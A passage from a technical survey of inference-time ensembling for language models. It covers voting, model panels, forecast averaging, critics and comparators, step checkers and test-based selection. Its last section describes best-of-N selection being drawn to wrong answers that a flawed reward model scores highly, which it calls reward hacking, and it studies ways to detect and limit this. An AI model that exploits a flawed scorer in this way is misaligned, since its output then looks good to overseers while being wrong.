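where *a* is the model's overall accuracy and *r* is the correlation between samples. With an accuracy of 60% and a correlation of 0.78, a vote can raise or lower accuracy by at most 10.6 points. In practice, the gains averaged only 11% to 21% of the limit, which would be one or two points here.

These gains were small partly because the prompts asked for the answer before the explanation. Two of the models reasoned first anyway, and their accuracy rose by 7.2 and 2.8 points when the number of voters increased from one to 30. The other models' accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +1.0 points. Voting can correct more errors when models reason first, because separate chains of reasoning can go wrong in different places. Raising the temperature also makes answers more varied, but for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters it increased coverage without changing the vote's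 accuracy, because the extra variety went into wrong answers.

### Panels of different models

The errors of different models are less correlated than those of repeated samples from one model, but the models also differ in ability. Fortuna and Bertalanič used half of the questions to choose the best panel of five models and tested it on the other half. The panel was right 83.2% of the time, which was 22 percentage points above its average member but below its strongest member, gpt-oss-20b, which was right 86.8% of the time on its own.

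*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a result that fits this pattern with newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option questions, reviewed by legal experts, without web access. Their vote scored 84.3%, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best, and beat 11 of the 15 models.

The panel's coverage of 98.4% is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time. The number of models that answered each question correctly is more informative. On 27 of the questions, at most three models were right. A plurality vote must fail on these, because the other 12 or more votes are split among three wrong options, so at least one of those options gets four or more. These questions account for more than half of the vote's errors, of which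 there were about 48. To get them right, a selector would have to recognise a correct answer that at least 12 of the 15 models had rejected. Some of the hardest questions also concerned a document missing from the prompt or a court ruling too recent for the models' training data.

### A test with nothing to check the answers

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested voting on questions whose answers a program can't easily check. They used five open models from three families, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. All the questions were yes-or-no or true-or-false. Thirty-five came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, and 100 each came from BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (common sense) and a new set of forecasting questions about events after the models' training.

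Each model answered each question 25 times at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 times at 1.0. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues held votes within each model and also pooled all five models into panels of 125 votes. They compared five rules:

- a simple majority;
- the answer given with the highest stated confidence;
- votes weighted by stated confidence;
- votes weighted by how popular the model expected the answer to be;
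- the "surprisingly popular" rule, which looks for an answer with more support than the voters predicted.

No rule consistently beat a single sampled answer. The table compares the average accuracy of one answer with that of a majority vote over 25 answers, at a temperature of 1.0.

| Model | Expert problems: one answer / vote | Facts: one answer / vote | Forecasts: one answer / vote |
|---|---|---|---|
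| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3% / 28.7% | 61.1% / 61.0% | 52.6% / 53.8% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 10.1% / 11.7% | 74.0% / 79.9% | 50.1% / 49.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 11.7% / 8.7% | 80.1% / 80.0% | 49.3% / 45.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2% / 25.1% | 74.8% / 77.0% | 49.8% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% / 20.2% | 69.9% / 69.9% | 51.8% / 52.1% |

The models did far worse than coin flips on the expert problems. The exam's creators had removed questions that leading models could already answer, so the remaining questions were bound to be ones where wrong answers were popular. The models did no better than chance on the forecasts, and voting can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

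The common-sense results look even worse for voting, but they are weak evidence that it does harm. For three of the four models with published figures, the vote scored more than 23 points below a single answer. A drop that large is possible only if the samples split almost evenly on many questions, yet changing the temperature altered the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases. The vote and single-answer scores may therefore come from different prompts or scoring methods.

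The samples were also small. With 100 questions, each vote's accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 to 10 points, so the experiment could have missed a real gain of three or four points. It does rule out large, dependable gains for these models and questions.

Yes-or-no questions are the least favourable setting for a plurality vote, since every wrong vote goes to the same answer, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favourable setting for voting. In the 40% example, the right answer won only because the wrong votes were split among several answers. The study's basic prompt also asked for only a yes or a no, without written reasoning. None of the five models tested is among the strongest of 2026, so the results may not carry over to those.

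The same study measured how answers concentrate in mathematics, using 200 samples on each of 128 problems from two competition-level sets. On MATH, the most common answer was wrong on 3.9% to 25.8% of problems, depending on the model, so a large vote would be right on roughly 74% to 96%. On AIME, which is harder, the most common answer was wrong on up to 75.8% of problems. When a vote on MATH failed, a single wrong answer accounted for 65% to 87% of the wrong responses. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that combining answers works in mathematics because a checker can filter out the wrong ones. A checker helps, but self-consistency gained 18 points on GSM8K without one.

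#### Agreement about nothing

Models might agree on wrong answers because they have read the same mistaken text. To test whether anything else contributes, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 prompts, each with 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right choice, so knowing facts couldn't help. Some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35.

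The measure, Cohen's kappa, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If both models used the four letters equally often, they would agree on 25% of the strings by chance, and a kappa of 0.35 would mean they agreed on 51%. Kappa would not rise just because both models chose the same letter most often, since the calculation subtracts the agreement this would produce. The models must have responded to particular strings in similar ways. Shared facts therefore can't be the only source of agreement between models, but the test doesn't show how much of their agreement on real questions has the same cause as their agreement on the strings.

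### The "surprisingly popular" answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that can find the right answer when most people are wrong. Each person answers the question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

The standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% of the crowd to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that many people get this wrong, so they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%, but only 80% vote yes. "No" gets 20% against a predicted 8%, so the rule selects it.

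The rule works because people who know the answer also know that others make the mistake, while those who make it don't realize it. MIT reports that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote in tests with people on subjects such as state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked their models what percentage of language models would answer yes. The models predicted the votes well, but the rule also needs a minority of voters who are right and foresee the majority's mistake. Repeated samples of one model all draw on the same knowledge, and even across the five models, no such minority appeared reliably. On the expert problems, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. Reversing the rule still isn't useful, because reversing a plain majority would also have done well on those problems, which were chosen to make models fail, and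 the reversed rule was no better than chance on the other sets. An appendix to the study reports large gains from the rule on the expert problems, but the results for individual models show none.

### Forecasts

Averaging has a better record when the answers are probabilities. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models for the probability of each of 31 events and took the median. Its accuracy was not statistically significantly different from that of forecasts by 925 people in a three-month tournament. With only 31 questions, the study could have missed a fairly large difference, but the models' median beat a forecast based on no information.

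Forecasters usually measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Because the error is squared, the averaging identity applies, and the mean forecast can't score worse than the average of its members' scores. If two models give 90% and 50% to an event that happens, their scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Averaging also uses information that a vote discards. Forecasts of 90%, 45% and 45% average 60%, although two of the three models would vote no.

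*AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that averaging several independent forecasts was critical to its system's accuracy and that minor variations on simple averaging did not meaningfully improve it.

The newest results are less encouraging for mixed panels. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark from November, the mean of four models had a Brier score of 0.219 and the median 0.215, compared with 0.217 for the best model alone. Prices on a prediction market, where people bet on the events, scored 0.176. Combining the models' average with the market price gave 0.179 at best, so the models did not improve on the market price. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, combining evaluators rarely beat the best one. The one improvement came from pairing two strong models, which raised the correlation with actual results from 0.74 to 0.77, but this gain was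 not statistically significant.

A likely reason is that the models make similar forecasts. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes earlier work showing that the forecasts of leading models can be highly correlated, so choosing models by accuracy alone doesn't produce the best panel.

### Estimates of quantities

Mixing models improves numerical estimates, but sampling one model repeatedly does very little. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on estimating a person's weight, an object's weight or a product's price from a photograph, with 100 photographs for each task. The median of the three models' answers at temperature zero beat 68% of individual guesses on average, close to the 65% that an earlier study had found for human crowds. For the two weight tasks, drawing 75 answers per photograph from each model, at temperatures from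 0.2 to 1.0, gave no significant improvement over the three answers at temperature zero.

In one example, two models guess a person's weight too low and a third guesses too high, so the median is closer to the truth than the typical guess. Resampling the third model would have produced more guesses that were too high. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) defines a crowd's diversity as weakly correlated errors, which requires more than a wide spread of estimates. Raising a model's temperature widens the spread but doesn't make the errors weakly correlated.

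Giving the model better information can matter more than either. Including the product's title in the prompt cut the average error of the median price estimate from 88% to 45%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same pattern in rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. A model's average error on each question accounted for about 87% of its squared error, so even unlimited samples could remove only the other 13%. But the combined estimate of five models from different developers was off by an average of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for the best of the five and 1.95 for the average one. About a quarter of the reference answers were implausible, so the exact sizes of these errors are uncertain.

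Across the five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, a vote among the same five models was less accurate than the best model alone. Individual errors do less harm when estimates are averaged, because estimates can be wrong in opposite directions. The average of a guess that is too low and one that is too high may be more accurate than either, while a vote can only return an answer that one of the voters gave.

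### Crowds of people and models

People make more varied mistakes than models, so adding people to a panel of models can help even if they are less accurate. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, asked people and 18 models whether news headlines were genuine or had been altered by swapping one group for another, such as men for women. The overlap in errors averaged 0.855 for pairs of models and 0.387 for pairs of people, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means complete overlap.

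The average person was right 55% of the time and the average model 61%. In groups of eight, a simple average of strong models was right 65.4% of the time, and replacing some of the models with people raised this to 67.8%. With randomly chosen models, adding people lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 64.1%. GPT-4o alone scored 72.1%, higher than any of these groups.

The mixed crowd overtook GPT-4o only after Abels and Lenaerts used labelled headlines to learn a weight for each member. With one weight per member, the mixed crowd reached 77.2%, and with separate weights for headlines about age, gender and ethnicity it reached 81.3%. Crowds of models alone, weighted in the same two ways, reached 73.8% and 75.2%. The models were more likely to accept good news about White people than good news about Black people. Simple averaging preserved this bias, but the best mixed crowd showed no significant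 bias of this kind.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, groups of physicians and models made better diagnoses than physicians or models alone. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, adding a person to a team of models always improved predictions of neuroscience results when the combination took each member's confidence into account. When it didn't, adding a person did not necessarily help.

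### Weighted votes and overturned majorities

Weighting the votes helped Abels and Lenaerts's headline crowd far more than it helped Kohli's nine judges, whose accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. The crowd had more to gain because its members made different mistakes and were good at different kinds of headline. Weighting can't do much for a panel whose members tend to be wrong about the same items.

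Without labels, the weights have to come from the answers themselves. Asking models for their confidence has worked poorly. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' experiment, stated confidence followed the consensus about as closely as it followed the truth. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) asked a small Qwen model for the probability that its answers were correct, and its estimates separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance.

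Sakai and colleagues got better results by using how consistently the model answered. They drew 128 answers to each question, divided them into 16 groups of eight, and had each group vote for its most common answer. A group whose answers agreed kept most of its vote, while a divided group passed most of its vote to groups with similar written reasoning, which could pass it on again.

In one case, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten had used unrelated arguments and the six had used very similar ones, so much of the ten's weight went to the six. The right answer won by 8.9 votes to 7.1.

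Over 12,032 questions, this raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. Among the questions without a lopsided vote, it corrected 366 wrong majority answers but overturned 185 right ones. The method does harm when the model is more consistent on a wrong answer than on the right one, and Sakai and colleagues found no way to detect such cases without labels. It also takes a lot of computation for a gain of 1.5 points. A model with 1.7 billion parameters produced the answers, but the program that compared the reasoning used one with 8 billion, and it might have been better to have the larger model answer the questions.

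He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, studied two-to-one splits among three models that had first discussed each question. Of 1,754 questions, 686 ended in such a split, and the dissenting model was right in 175 of those, or 25.5%. Overturning a majority improves accuracy only when the minority is more likely to be right than the majority, so a good method has to keep the majority's answer in most splits.

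| Method | Majorities rightly overturned | Majorities wrongly overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| Let GPT-4o read the discussion and decide | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Classifier trained on labelled cases | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The classifier, a set of gradient-boosted trees, uses features such as how often each side endorsed the other's arguments, whether the dissenter held firm throughout, and GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning. He and colleagues chose its threshold separately for each data set, using the same predictions they scored it on, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller. With one threshold for all the data sets, the gain was 1.1 points.

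### Finding out whether a vote will help

Voting corrects occasional slips but not misconceptions. If a model can solve a problem but sometimes miscalculates, its wrong answers will vary while the right one recurs. If it has learned something false, most of its samples will repeat the error, and other models may well have learned it too. The votes can be unanimous in either case, so they can't distinguish the two on their own.

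A set of labelled questions can show whether voting will help. Suppose a model is sampled 20 times on each of 200 questions, and 60% of all the answers are right. If the right answer is the most common one on 72% of the questions, a large vote will gain about 12 points over a single answer. If that share is only 58%, the vote will lose two points, and a single answer is more accurate and takes less compute. For a panel of different models, the vote also has to beat the best member to be worth using.

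The same samples also show how often the right answer appears but isn't the most common one. Plurality voting gets these cases wrong, so picking the right answer requires a selector that judges candidates by something other than how often they appear.

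## Picking the best candidate with an imperfect judge

A selector can return a correct answer only if the model generates one and the selector recognises it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that the first can happen far more often than the second. On 128 problems from MATH, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, reaches 98% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while the accuracy of a majority vote among the samples stays near 43%.

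### Coverage and its ceiling

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent try. It fails eight times in a row with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%, so at least one of eight tries is right 83% of the time. With 20 tries the figure is 99%.

This calculation works for a single task but gives too high a result when applied to a model's average accuracy over many tasks. If a model solves each task in one half of the set 40% of the time and never solves any in the other half, its average is still 20%, but eight tries cover only 49% of the tasks, and no number of tries can cover more than 50%.

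Real models resemble this mixture. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average, so ten tries at each would cover 96% of them if all were equally hard. Using the model's success rate on each problem, Iyengar calculates that ten tries would cover only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

If *q* is the model's chance of solving a task in one try, coverage after *k* tries is the average of 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k* over all tasks. As *k* grows, 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k* approaches 1 for every task with *q* above zero and stays at 0 for the rest. The ceiling on coverage is therefore the share of tasks that the model has any chance of solving. This ceiling is hard to measure, because a task that the model solves once in 10,000 tries will probably go unsolved in eight. Coverage on the MATH problems reached 98% only because the data include 10,000 samples for each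 one.

Adding a second model raises the ceiling only if it can solve tasks that the first can't. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the older Gemma-7B mostly fail on the same MATH problems. If their failures were independent, mixing their samples would add five points of coverage, but Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6 points. Systems also share failures on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks in which a system must change a project's code so that hidden tests pass. Of 175 systems submitted to it, all failed on the same 26 tasks.

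### Critics, comparisons and a winner

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyses a four-step selector that uses a language model in two roles: as a critic, which accepts or rejects a single candidate, and as a comparator, which chooses the better of two.

1. Draw *k* candidates.
2. Run the critic *m* times on each candidate, and discard any candidate that it rejects even once.
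3. Run the comparator *r* times on every pair of survivors, where *r* is odd, and let the majority decide each pair.
4. Return the candidate that wins the most pairings.

The analysis assumes that the critic never rejects a good candidate and rejects a bad one with probability at least *b* on each call. Given a good candidate and a bad one, the comparator chooses the good one with probability at least ½ + *s*, so *s* is its edge. Repeated calls must also be independent. The probability that the procedure fails to return a good candidate is then at most

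(probability that none of the *k* candidates is good) + *k*² exp(−*bm* − 2*rs*²).

The second term is the selection error. Given one good candidate and one bad one, the bad one survives all *m* critic calls with probability at most (1 − *b*)^*m*, which is at most exp(−*bm*). If it survives, the good candidate loses the majority of *r* comparisons with probability at most exp(−2*rs*²), by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely the average of independent votes is to stray far from its expected value. Multiplying these two bounds gives an upper bound on the chance that the bad candidate survives and beats the good one. There are at most *k*² such pairs, so multiplying by *k*² bounds the chance that this happens in any pair.

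If no pair goes wrong, every good candidate beats every surviving bad one. With five bad survivors, for example, each good candidate has at least five wins and each bad one has at most four, so the winner is good.

With eight candidates, a comparator edge of 0.2 and no critic, reducing the selection error to 1% takes 111 comparisons per pair. Five calls to a critic that rejects half of the bad candidates lower this to 79.

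The number of pairings grows quickly if every candidate is compared with every other. Eight candidates need 28 pairings, while a knockout tournament needs only seven. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) proves a similar result for the knockout tournament, whose failure probability also falls exponentially if the model can sometimes generate a right answer and does better than chance at comparing a right answer with a wrong one.

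### How far the comparison with boosting goes

The comparator's edge corresponds to the weak learner's edge in boosting. AdaBoost's training error after *T* rounds with an edge of *g* is at most exp(−2*g*²*T*), and the error on one pair after *r* comparisons with an edge of *s* is at most exp(−2*rs*²). In both cases, enough repetition brings the error close to zero as long as the edge is above zero.

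With an edge of 0.09, it takes ln(100)/(2 × 0.09²), or about 284, independent comparisons to bring the bound for one pair down to 1%. The bound overestimates the number needed, and about 160 comparisons would be enough. With an edge of 0.40, the bound requires only 15.

Unlike AdaBoost, the selector has no labels and trains nothing. It asks the same model the same question repeatedly, so its guarantee requires independent judgments and is closer to Condorcet's jury theorem, with each comparison counting as a vote.

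The edge must also hold for every pair of a good and a bad candidate, not just on average. Suppose a comparator is right every time on 59% of pairs and wrong every time on the other 41%. Its average edge is 0.09, but comparing the same pair 284 times gives the same result as comparing it once.

Real judges come close to this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates that repeated votes from a Qwen3 judge have a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. By the formula for effective votes, even an unlimited number is worth at most 1.06 independent votes. For MiniMax judges the correlation was about 0.7, which allows about 1.5 effective votes. Using different models helps somewhat, though Kohli's nine judges amounted to only about two independent ones.

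Extra judgments can even make the accepted candidates worse. Iyengar compared a single call to one of eight judging models, chosen at random, with a majority of nine such calls. On MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, the majority accepted 95.5% of right answers, up from 93.1%, but also accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7%. Wrong acceptances grew by a larger factor, so the share of accepted answers that were right fell slightly. A third of all the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and taking more votes makes mistakes like these more likely.

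On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges were wrong on the same answers less often. A majority vote of nine judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. With 64 candidates per question, this raised final accuracy by 4.8 points.

### Repairing software

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested their approach on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. One try solved 67.0% of the tasks. With eight tries, at least one candidate was right on 79.0% of the tasks, and the selector picked a correct one on 76.4% without access to the hidden tests. That is 78% of the possible gain over a single try. However, the 67.0% comes from a separate run. The eight candidates were right 68.4% of the time on average, and from that baseline the selector achieved 75% of the possible gain.

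The selector in this experiment was more lenient than the one in the theorem. It ran the critic five times on each candidate and discarded only candidates that the critic never approved. Judging models often favour an answer because of its position in the pair, so the selector ran the comparator on each pair in both orders, and a candidate won only if the comparator chose it both times.

The system failed on 118 tasks. On 105 of these, none of the eight candidates was correct, so a better selector could have fixed only the other 13. Generating more candidates would not have helped much either, since using 16 raised the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate only to 79.2%.

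Most of the improvement came from the comparator, which reached 75.8% without any critic. Adding the lenient critic rule solved three more tasks. Requiring all five approvals solved only one more, because a strict rule also discards good candidates. If a critic accepts a good candidate 94% of the time, only 73% of good candidates pass all five independent calls.

Comparing each pair more than once added little accuracy. Generating eight candidates cost about $0.90 per task. One comparison per pair, in both orders, cost another $0.07 and raised accuracy from 68.4% to 75.5%. Three comparisons per pair reached 76.2%, while 15 reached only 75.9% and brought the cost of judging to $0.96. Independent comparisons that were consistently better than chance would have kept raising accuracy toward 79.0%, so this plateau is further evidence that the judgments are correlated.

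The whole system cost $1.10 to $1.40 per task, depending on the amount of judging. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, is listed with the same 76.4% accuracy at $1.05. The costs come from different settings, but they suggest that selecting among small-model candidates was roughly as cost-effective as using a larger model, and no more so.

#### Giving the judge more information

Another experiment kept the candidates fixed and changed only what the comparator could read. Qwen3.6-27B generated the candidates, and at least one was right on 79.2% of the tasks. When the comparator saw only the bug report and the two proposed changes, its edge was 0.04 and the system solved 67.0% of the tasks. When it could also read the rest of the project's code, its edge rose to 0.09 and the system solved 69.6%.

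Sunkaraneni and colleagues report that letting the judge read the project's code raised the share of the possible gain from 24% to 40%. Those shares imply that a single try succeeds about 63% of the time, but elsewhere the paper gives 66.4% for eight candidates from the same model with the same coverage. The shares would be 5% and 25% with that baseline. The improvement doesn't depend on the baseline, and it shows that better information can help where repeating the same judgment doesn't. Reading the code also made each judgment much slower.

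### Where judging helps and where it hurts

The same researchers tried their selectors on other tasks, with five or eight candidates each. The "simple rule" column gives a way to choose from the same candidates using less compute.

| Task | One try | Simple rule | Language-model selector | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder MATH problems | 48.8% | 58.6% (vote) | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| GSM-Plus, school mathematics | 49.1% | 66.9% (vote) | 75.5% | 83.6% |
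| LiveCodeBench, programming | 70.2% | 75.2% (public tests) | 75.2% | 81.0% |
| miniF2F-hard, formal proofs | 19.5% | – | 25.0% | 32.3% |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4-31B candidates | 56.0% | 62.8% (shortest change) | 61.0% | 74.8% |
| Blocksworld, planning | 59.5% | 99.0% (plan checker) | 99.0% | – |
| CommonGen, sentences with required words | 80.5% | 80.5% (vote) | 73.0% | – |

Judging clearly beat voting in mathematics, where the comparator's edge was about 0.4. Qwen3-1.7B judged answers written by older Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The newer model may be able to solve many of these problems itself, so some of the gain may come from that ability. Judging also used 98% of the tokens.

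Comparing candidates worked better than scoring them one at a time. On GSM-Plus, the critic's scores had a tie for first place on 56% of problems with two candidates and on 93% with eight. The critic's share of the possible gain fell from 54% to 40%, while the comparator's stayed between 77% and 80%.

The formal-proof result is suggestive but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.064). The selector chose among five candidate proofs without running Lean, a program that checks proofs. Running Lean on all five would find a valid proof whenever there was one, which is 32.3% of the time. On Blocksworld, a task of planning how to rearrange stacked blocks, a program that checks plans matched the language-model selector with about a sixth of the tokens.

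On the Gemma candidates, the judge did better than a random pick but slightly worse than the crude rule of choosing the shortest change. On candidates from another model, that rule scored only 29.4%, against 53.8% for a random pick. On CommonGen, where the task is to write a sentence that includes certain words, judging made the results worse because the comparator's preferences didn't match that requirement. Repeating its judgments would only make the selector choose the wrong sentence more reliably.

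### Checking one step at a time

A single bad step can ruin a long solution, so judging only complete solutions wastes many good partial ones. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learned checker that judges individual steps can turn a weak generator into a reliable one.

They assume that whenever all the steps so far are correct, the generator's next step is correct with probability at least α. On its own, the generator may complete a correct solution of *L* steps only α^*L* of the time. With ten steps and α = 0.5, that is about one attempt in 1,000.

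With a perfect step checker, the generator can retry a wrong step instead of starting the whole solution again. For example, when solving √(*y* − 1) = 4, the generator might first write *y* − 1 = 8, which the checker rejects. It tries again and writes *y* − 1 = 16, which the checker accepts, and then moves on to *y* = 17. With ten steps and α = 0.5, the generator needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in total.

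If the generator fails too many times at one step, the system answers "I don't know". Balcan and colleagues set the limit at (1/α) ln(*NL*/δ) tries, where *N* is the number of generators and δ is the acceptable chance of running out of tries. With one generator and δ = 0.01, the limit is 14 tries per step. The chance of 14 failures in a row at one or more of the ten steps is about 0.06%.

Different generators can be good at different steps. One might handle the calculus in a proof and another the geometry, so together they can solve problems that neither can solve alone. The theorem requires only that, at each step, at least one generator has a chance of at least α of getting it right.

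#### Two kinds of checking error

A learned checker sometimes accepts wrong steps and sometimes rejects right ones, and in the ten-step example the first mistake is worse. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong steps but never rejects a right one, each accepted step is right with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 95.2%, and the whole solution is right only 61% of the time. If it instead rejects 5% of right steps at random but never accepts a wrong one, every completed solution is right, and the system gives up only about 0.1% of the time.

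Balcan and colleagues therefore limit the two errors separately. They train the checker on the generator's attempts, and an expert labels the steps. Suppose the checker can make at most one wrong acceptance and 99 wrong rejections in training before it is perfect, and the combined error target is 10%. The theorem divides this target in the same proportion, so the finished system gives a wrong solution to at most 0.1% of new problems. If the generator meets the α condition on 80% of problems and δ is 0.01, the system answers "I don't know" to at most 31%. These limits hold with 99% probability over the training process. The first stage of training alone would use about 8,000 problems.

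The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The set of possible checkers must include a perfect one, and the problem and the previous steps must be enough to judge each step. New problems must come from the same source as the training problems. A "correct" step also has to make progress, or the system could keep writing true but useless statements. A stored list of solutions can provide the expert labels, but only if it contains every correct solution to each training problem.

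The checker must also train on attempts guided by its own decisions. If it trains only on attempts guided by a perfect checker, its training data won't include what the generator does after a wrong rejection, and it can wrongly accept far more often.

This is closer to boosting than repeated judging is, because labels correct the checker's mistakes one by one. But the generator never changes, and the result is a theorem that has not yet been tested on language models.

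A way to check finished answers doesn't guarantee a way to check steps. A completed sudoku is easy to verify, but checking whether a half-filled grid can still be completed may require solving it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a formal version of this gap for logic circuits. Small errors in checking steps can also build up over a long chain. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proposes an algorithm that sometimes erases text it has already generated, and proves that this backtracking can limit the build-up under its model of checker errors.

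#### Judging only where solutions disagree

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, also look at individual steps, but only where candidate solutions diverge. Their system, AgentAuditor, merges matching steps from several solutions into a tree. At each fork, a judging model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses a branch.

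With small Llama and Qwen models, AgentAuditor was about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote, averaged over four ways of organising the models and four benchmarks. A judge that read whole answers did about as well as the vote. On school mathematics problems where the majority vote was wrong but some candidate was right, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65% of the time. Part of the gain comes from how Yang and colleagues trained the judge, using labelled forks so that it would not simply follow the more popular branch.

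### Tests and proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean is the most dependable selector, but most tasks have no such checker. The checker accepts only valid proofs, so the system's accuracy equals its coverage as long as the formal statement matches the intended question.

Programs usually come with tests, which try only some of the possible inputs. A wrong program can therefore pass, and, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out, a faulty test can also reject a correct one. Suppose each try is right with probability *p*, and that the tests accept right programs with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*. If the system returns a random program from those that pass, its accuracy approaches

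*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

as the number of tries grows. With *p* = 0.2, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the limit is 69%. Eight tries reach 63%, compared with a coverage of 83%. On a harder task with *p* = 0.01, the same tests give a limit of only 8%, because nearly all the programs that pass are wrong.

A weak model therefore can't make up for its weakness just by trying more often. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds that if accepting a wrong program that passes the tests does harm, extra tries soon stop helping and then make the overall result worse. The model solves the easy tasks in a few tries, so later tries go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

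Stronger models' mistakes are harder for tests to catch. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. GPT-4o still wrote correct programs far more often, but its wrong ones were probably closer to being right, so catching them took more thorough tests. Anyone who switches to a stronger generator should measure the selector's error rates again.

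A strict selector can lower the success rate when there are very few candidates. Iyengar tested a language model that estimates whether a proposed code change is correct. With only one candidate, rejecting every change with an estimate below 0.5 lowered success on SWE-bench from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system had no alternative when it rejected a correct change. The best threshold became stricter as the number of candidates grew.

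### Pushing a flawed score too hard

A reward model is a learned program that gives each answer a numerical score. Best-of-*N* selection draws *N* candidates and returns the one with the highest score. The method works well when *N* is small but can fail when *N* is large, because more candidates make it more likely that one is a wrong answer with an unusually high score.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right and score 7 out of 10. Another 69% are wrong and score 3, and the last 1% are wrong but score 10. Best-of-*N* succeeds if at least one candidate scores 7 and none scores 10, which has probability 0.99^*N* − 0.69^*N*.

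| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | 76% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Best-of-*N* accuracy | 30% | 73% | 88% | 72% | 37% |

Accuracy peaks at ten candidates. With 100, the model has almost certainly written a right answer, but the system usually returns a wrong one. The score tracks correctness well for typical answers but poorly for the highest-scoring ones, and when *N* is large, the system chooses among those. Researchers call this failure reward hacking.

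Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when it happens. If the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, the average scores determine whether a second candidate helps, and the spreads determine what happens in the long run. Accuracy rises and then falls towards zero if right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

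*N* = exp(*D*² / (2*S*²)),

where *D* is the difference between the average scores and *S* is the difference between the standard deviations. If right answers score 1.5 points higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the crossover comes at about 90 candidates. Doubling *S* would bring it down to about three.

Yano and colleagues scored thousands of sets of real answers with six reward models. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more variable ones, so a wrong answer can get the top score when there are many candidates. They also tested a rule that estimates the crossover from the scores alone and stops sampling there. It saved computation and improved accuracy on the sets where reward hacking occurred, but didn't improve accuracy where more candidates kept helping. The rule assumes that the higher-scoring group of answers is the right one,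 which can't be checked without labels. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead uses pessimism, which marks down candidates whose scores are uncertain and doesn't require retraining the reward model.

### Choosing a selector

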